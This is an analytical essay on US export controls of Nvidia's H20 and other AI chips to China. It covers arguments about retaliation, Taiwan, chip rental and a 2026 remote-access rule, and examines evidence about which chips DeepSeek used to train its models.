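Leicht suggests China could respond by sabotaging American AI projects, starting a state-run AI programme, restricting more raw materials or moving faster on Taiwan. Supporters of sales who believe the United States is already winning have good reason not to risk these responses.

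Inference chips are probably useful for more than deployment. Leicht grants that H20s can improve existing models but holds that a country importing only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model. But China has other chips, and using H20s to serve users can free those chips for training. Some critics would therefore limit China's total computing power. Leicht replies that Beijing would see such a limit as an attempt to hold back its economy, whatever Washington called it, and he is probably right about that.

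After Washington lifted its ban on selling the H20, Chinese officials told companies not to buy it. They would hardly have done so if they considered the chips essential to China's growth. Leicht attributes the warnings partly to Washington's policy reversals, and a country may resent a ban on a product it refuses to buy. But the refusal makes it hard to believe that withholding the H20 alone would have led to drastic retaliation.

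Leicht also objects that each H20 sold to a Chinese customer frees a Huawei chip for export, so sales could help create the foreign competitor that Sacks wants to prevent. Huawei has had few chips to spare so far, which limits this risk.

### The Taiwan argument

TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, has its headquarters, research and most advanced factories in Taiwan. Ben Thompson argued in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (Stratechery, February 2025) that China has a strong incentive to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs TSMC's chips, because a war would probably destroy the factories. Export controls weaken that incentive by pushing China towards its own manufacturers, while American AI companies still depend completely on Taiwan. In *Tough Decisions and Tradeoffs*, his colleague Daman Rangoola summed up the conclusion as letting China develop its AI so that it depends on Taiwan as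 much as the United States does.

On ChinaTalk, Heim accepted this "on the margin". Schneider thought a Chinese leader deciding whether to go to war would first consider about a dozen other things, such as the state of the army and whether the United States and Japan would fight. He said an American lead in AI could also deter an invasion if it gave American and Taiwanese forces a military advantage.

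Miller pointed out that most of the advanced chips China gets from Taiwan are for phones and personal computers. Most Chinese companies other than Huawei can still have TSMC make their non-AI chips. China therefore already depends on Taiwan, and H20 sales would add only a little to that dependence. Beijing has also shown that it will give up the H20 voluntarily.

### How soon AI becomes decisive

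Heim said much of the disagreement is about timing. Chips improve exponentially, so he expected nobody to be talking about H20s in five or six years. If AI doesn't transform economies or armies before then, selling H20s does little harm to the United States. In August 2025, Heim was very uncertain, but he thought AI could become very important within three or four years and preferred to guard against that possibility.

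The H20 may age more slowly than he implied. According to Somala, the computing speed of AI chips triples about every two years, while their memory bandwidth grows only 1.6-fold in the same period. If both trends continued for five years, new chips would calculate about 16 times as fast but read their memory only about three times as fast. An H20 would be impractical for training but still of some use for inference. That makes early sales riskier, because the chips would still be in use if AI became decisive towards the end of the decade.

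### Renting computing power instead of selling chips

Heim suggested renting China computing power that the provider could cut off, instead of selling it chips. American cloud companies would then earn money alongside Nvidia. Renting would not necessarily make Chinese AI weaker while the rental lasted, since a company could do far more with a rented Blackwell than with an H20 it owned. Leicht liked the idea but doubted that Beijing would let its economy depend on foreign data centres that could be switched off at any moment.

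Much of the overseas capacity is also outside American companies' control. Heim said that ByteDance was building large clusters in Malaysia, where it could buy any chips it wanted. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026).

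In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to GPUs, which it said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide companies headquartered in China, or their foreign subsidiaries, with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. About 760 H100s or H200s reach that level, and together they calculate as fast as roughly 5,000 H20s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting its chips between them. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

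Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes another exemption, for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The rule mainly concerns chips more powerful than the H20, which IFP placed in a different export category in 2025.

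Heim's plan, which depended on providers knowing their customers, remains possible under the new rule, but much depends on how many licences BIS grants. Nvidia halted its Hopper shipments to China in the same week, so if BIS refuses most of them, Chinese companies will lose rented chips as well as imported ones. Leicht's warning about a campaign against all Chinese use of AI would then be harder to dismiss than it was when the dispute was only about the H20.

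## What does DeepSeek's hardware show about export controls?

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Opponents of export controls said DeepSeek had nearly caught up with American companies despite the controls. Supporters replied that it had done so using Nvidia chips, including H20s that Washington could have kept out of China.

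DeepSeek has confirmed that it used Nvidia chips. There is much less evidence that the H20 in particular mattered, or that banning it would have slowed the company down.

### The chips DeepSeek disclosed

R1 is a further-trained version of V3, a model DeepSeek had released a month earlier. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. The main training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

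That figure covers only the official training of V3. It leaves out earlier research and test runs, and it is an estimate of what renting the hardware would have cost, not what the company paid for it.

All this comes from DeepSeek itself, which had a reason to be careful, since Nvidia could never legally sell the H100 in China. But the numbers are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so each H800 would have averaged about a third of its rated 16-bit speed. CSIS also cites Ben Thompson, who observed that many of DeepSeek's engineering methods suit chips with slow links. That is good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, though it can't rule out other chips elsewhere in the company.

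*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, about 11 times as many as V3 took. Most of the gap probably comes from the models' designs, since Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, also about 11 times as many as V3 uses. The paper concludes that export controls can't completely stop a country from building models close to the frontier.

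V3 supports that conclusion, but it is weak evidence about the H20. DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to match the computing speed of its 2,048 H800s. CSIS attributes much of DeepSeek's success to the flawed controls of October 2022. Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that H800 sales would undermine the policy, but did not stop them until October 2023.

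### Estimates of DeepSeek's whole stock

SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 50,000 Hopper chips. CSIS breaks this down as at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 older A100s. SemiAnalysis put their spending on servers at $1.63 billion, nearly 300 times the cost DeepSeek gave for training V3. The A100s are the best-supported part of the estimate, because the Financial Times separately reported that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of them by mid-2022.

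In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a figure of over 60,000 Nvidia chips for DeepSeek. Claims Journal (2025) reported that lawmakers took the figure from SemiAnalysis, and it matches the 50,000 Hopper chips plus the A100s, so it isn't independent confirmation.

If the estimate is right, H20s made up 60% of DeepSeek's Hopper chips and provided about 18% of their combined computing speed and about 64% of their memory bandwidth. The H20s would therefore have provided a small part of DeepSeek's training capacity but, if it used them for inference, most of its inference capacity.

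### Amodei's case for banning the H20

Within days of R1's release, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, responded to the claim that the controls had failed. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that V3's training cost was roughly on trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged that V3 was worse than the leading American models, by enough to account for another twofold difference in cost. On those figures, a model like V3 would normally cost about an eighth as much to train as American models from a year earlier.

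Amodei cautiously accepted the report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips. He guessed that the major American companies had only two or three times as many, so DeepSeek had not been much more constrained than they were. He thought the controls were meant to keep China from getting millions of chips, not to stop a company from getting tens of thousands. Millions was the number he thought China would need to build AI smarter than almost all humans, which he expected in 2026 or 2027. He wanted the H20, which was still legal to sell to China, banned because it was efficient at generating text, though less so at training.

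Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and his figure for its chips also comes from SemiAnalysis. His reasoning also makes DeepSeek a weak example for either side. If the company had nearly enough chips, its success can't show that controls fail when they cause a real shortage, or that the H20s were decisive.

### Did H20s make R1 possible?

The House Select Committee on the CCP went further in July 2025, telling Commerce Secretary Lutnick that its April report had shown that H20s "directly enabled" the development of R1. In August it called the chips "instrumental" in *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*.

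The committee had been more cautious in April, when it wrote in its summary of the report, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), that DeepSeek had "reportedly" used over 60,000 Nvidia chips and might have got them by evading the controls. ML Strategies, a Washington consultancy, quotes the report itself as referring to tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted from export" to China. That description doesn't imply smuggling, because Nvidia had sold the H800 legally until October 2023, and the H20 had needed a licence for only a week when the report came out.

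The claim about R1 is an official finding, but the known evidence for DeepSeek's H20s is an analyst's estimate. In its July letter, the committee called R1 "inference-heavy" without explaining how the H20s contributed to it.

In statistics from early 2025, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, DeepSeek said it ran all its V3 and R1 services on Nvidia H800 chips. Over 24 hours at the end of February, it used about 1,800 chips on average and about 2,200 at peak. It moved some of them to research and training at night. In September 2025, DeepSeek said in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper that it had trained R1 on 512 H800s.

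H20s could still have helped DeepSeek develop R1. DeepSeek taught R1 to reason by having a model attempt many problems and reinforcing the attempts that worked, and generating those attempts is inference. The company may have used H20s for experiments of this kind, or to produce training examples. But Amodei thought that turning V3 into R1 had probably been very cheap. If so, DeepSeek could have managed without H20s. CSIS mentions a claim from Chinese media that DeepSeek trained R1 on banned H100s.

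The House Select Committee on the CCP later obtained records from Nvidia about the technical help it gave DeepSeek with the H800. The committee's January letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) quotes Nvidia staff on the "optimized co-design" behind V3 and on the model's 2.788 million chip-hours. Both details appear word for word in DeepSeek's published report, so they add nothing to the evidence on V3's cost. The records are more useful as a sign that Nvidia supplied engineering help as well as chips.

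### Nvidia's reply to Pottinger and Tobin

Matt Pottinger and Liza Tobin, who had both signed the July letter against H20 sales, argued against the sales again in *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (The Free Press, August 11, 2025). They wrote that China "desperately needs these chips to make its AI smarter."

Nvidia responded by endorsing on X a Wall Street Journal piece by Aaron Ginn, co-founder of the AI company Hydra Host, who had written it in reply to the pair. Nvidia added that the H20 controls "didn't slow China" and had only held back American leadership, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress* (2025). A reader posted what appears to be Ginn's text below that article. In it, Ginn argues that the Chinese company Z.ai made its breakthroughs on chips more advanced than the H20, and that DeepSeek kept releasing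 models despite American policy.

The ban lasted only about three months, and Chinese companies kept the H20s they already owned, so models released in those months can't show what a lasting ban would do.

Ginn's point about Z.ai is better evidence that the H20 isn't essential. It also implies that better chips matter a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that chip controls are useless. Tom's Hardware adds that Chinese companies had smuggled in $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in three months. That is a serious breach of the controls, but a sixteenth of the $16 billion H20 order that the April ban blocked.

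### Training on Huawei's chips

Accounts of DeepSeek's next model suggest that Nvidia's chips were hard to replace. *Supercharging China's AI capabilities would be a mistake*, an October 2025 Washington Examiner opinion article by Jeff Smith and Bryan Burack of the Heritage Foundation, says that DeepSeek delayed the model after "persistent technical issues" in training it on Chinese chips. The article quotes an account that blamed unstable hardware, slow links between chips and poor software. Smith and Burack oppose chip sales and were relaying a press report, but its details fit the weaknesses of Huawei's software and the overheating that Heim described.

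Huawei's chips have since done at least part of the training for a DeepSeek model. According to the Shenzhen government, a Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs in June 2026 to adjust all the weights of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). But DeepSeek didn't do this work itself, and it was only post-training, the stage after the main training run. For DeepSeek's V3, post-training took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours.

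DeepSeek wants to train on Huawei's chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering chips for training as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. DeepSeek is also helping Huawei design future chips, according to two people cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*.

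### Blackwell chips in DeepSeek's 2026 models

Nvidia has never had permission to sell its Blackwell chips in China, as far as anyone has reported. The claim that DeepSeek was getting banned chips anyway dates back at least to a press report of December 10, 2025. Two days later, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) told Lutnick that the report had "revealed" DeepSeek's reliance on smuggled Nvidia chips, but the committee was repeating the report's claim, not making a finding of its own. American officials and other press reports later named Blackwell specifically, but nobody published technical evidence.

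Will DePue looked for evidence of which chips had trained the models in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs on November 12, 2026. Before training, software fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers calculated from a starting number called a seed. The arrangement of these numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of that arrangement survive in the finished weights. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for ones that reproduced the traces.

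DeepSeek released V4-Flash and V4-Pro in April 2026. V4-Flash matched a chip with 148 cores and V4-Pro one with 152, and both are core counts of Blackwell chips. V3 matched the Hopper generation, as DeepSeek had said, although the method can't tell an H800 from an H100. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The best match for each model matched to Blackwell was at least 49 standard deviations, while chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 in a search of that size.

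This is an outside analysis, but it is much stronger evidence than the anonymous reports. It identifies only the chip used to create the starting weights, and DePue infers that the model was trained on the same kind of chip. This is reasonable, since a company would have little reason to start a model on one cluster and train it on another.

The analysis can't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. DeepSeek could have used smuggled chips in China or rented chips abroad, which was generally legal before the November 2026 rule. If it rented them, V4 is evidence of a gap in the law rather than of smuggling.

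DePue's best estimate was that V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, within a full range of 750 to 6,000. At his price of roughly $70,000 each, 2,000 to 2,500 chips would cost $140–175 million. Amodei had conceded that a billion dollars of trade could be hidden from the authorities, so controls that work as he described could easily miss a cluster of this size. Such a cluster is also well above the threshold in the new rule on remote access.

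Less is known about the chips that run V4 for users. DeepSeek's statistics from February 2025 cover only V3 and R1. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese labs increasingly run their finished models on domestic chips. This makes Huawei a likely supplier, but the report is about the labs in general.

### Would a ban have slowed DeepSeek?

Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Critics of chip sales often quote this. IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes it and argues that Chinese companies would have developed powerful models much faster with full access to American chips. DeepSeek's move to Blackwell also suggests that it found its legal supply of chips inadequate.

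But Liang made the remark in 2024, when Chinese companies could buy H20s without a licence. He was complaining about the lack of better chips, and the H20 had evidently not solved his problem. His remark supports the ban on the H100 and Blackwell and is a reason to keep the H200 out of China, but it is much weaker evidence for banning the H20.

If Washington had banned the H20 from the start, DeepSeek could still have trained V3 and R1 on the H800s it disclosed. But by SemiAnalysis's estimate, it would have had nearly two-thirds less Hopper memory bandwidth. It would probably have run fewer experiments and generated less training data, and it might have had to move H800s from research to serving users. That could have delayed R1, but nobody outside the company knows how heavily it used its H20s.

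A ban would probably have mattered more to other Chinese companies than to DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so any company with enough chips can run R1 for its own customers. In February 2025, DeepSeek served all its users with an average of about 1,800 H800s, whereas ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered 1.3 million H20s.
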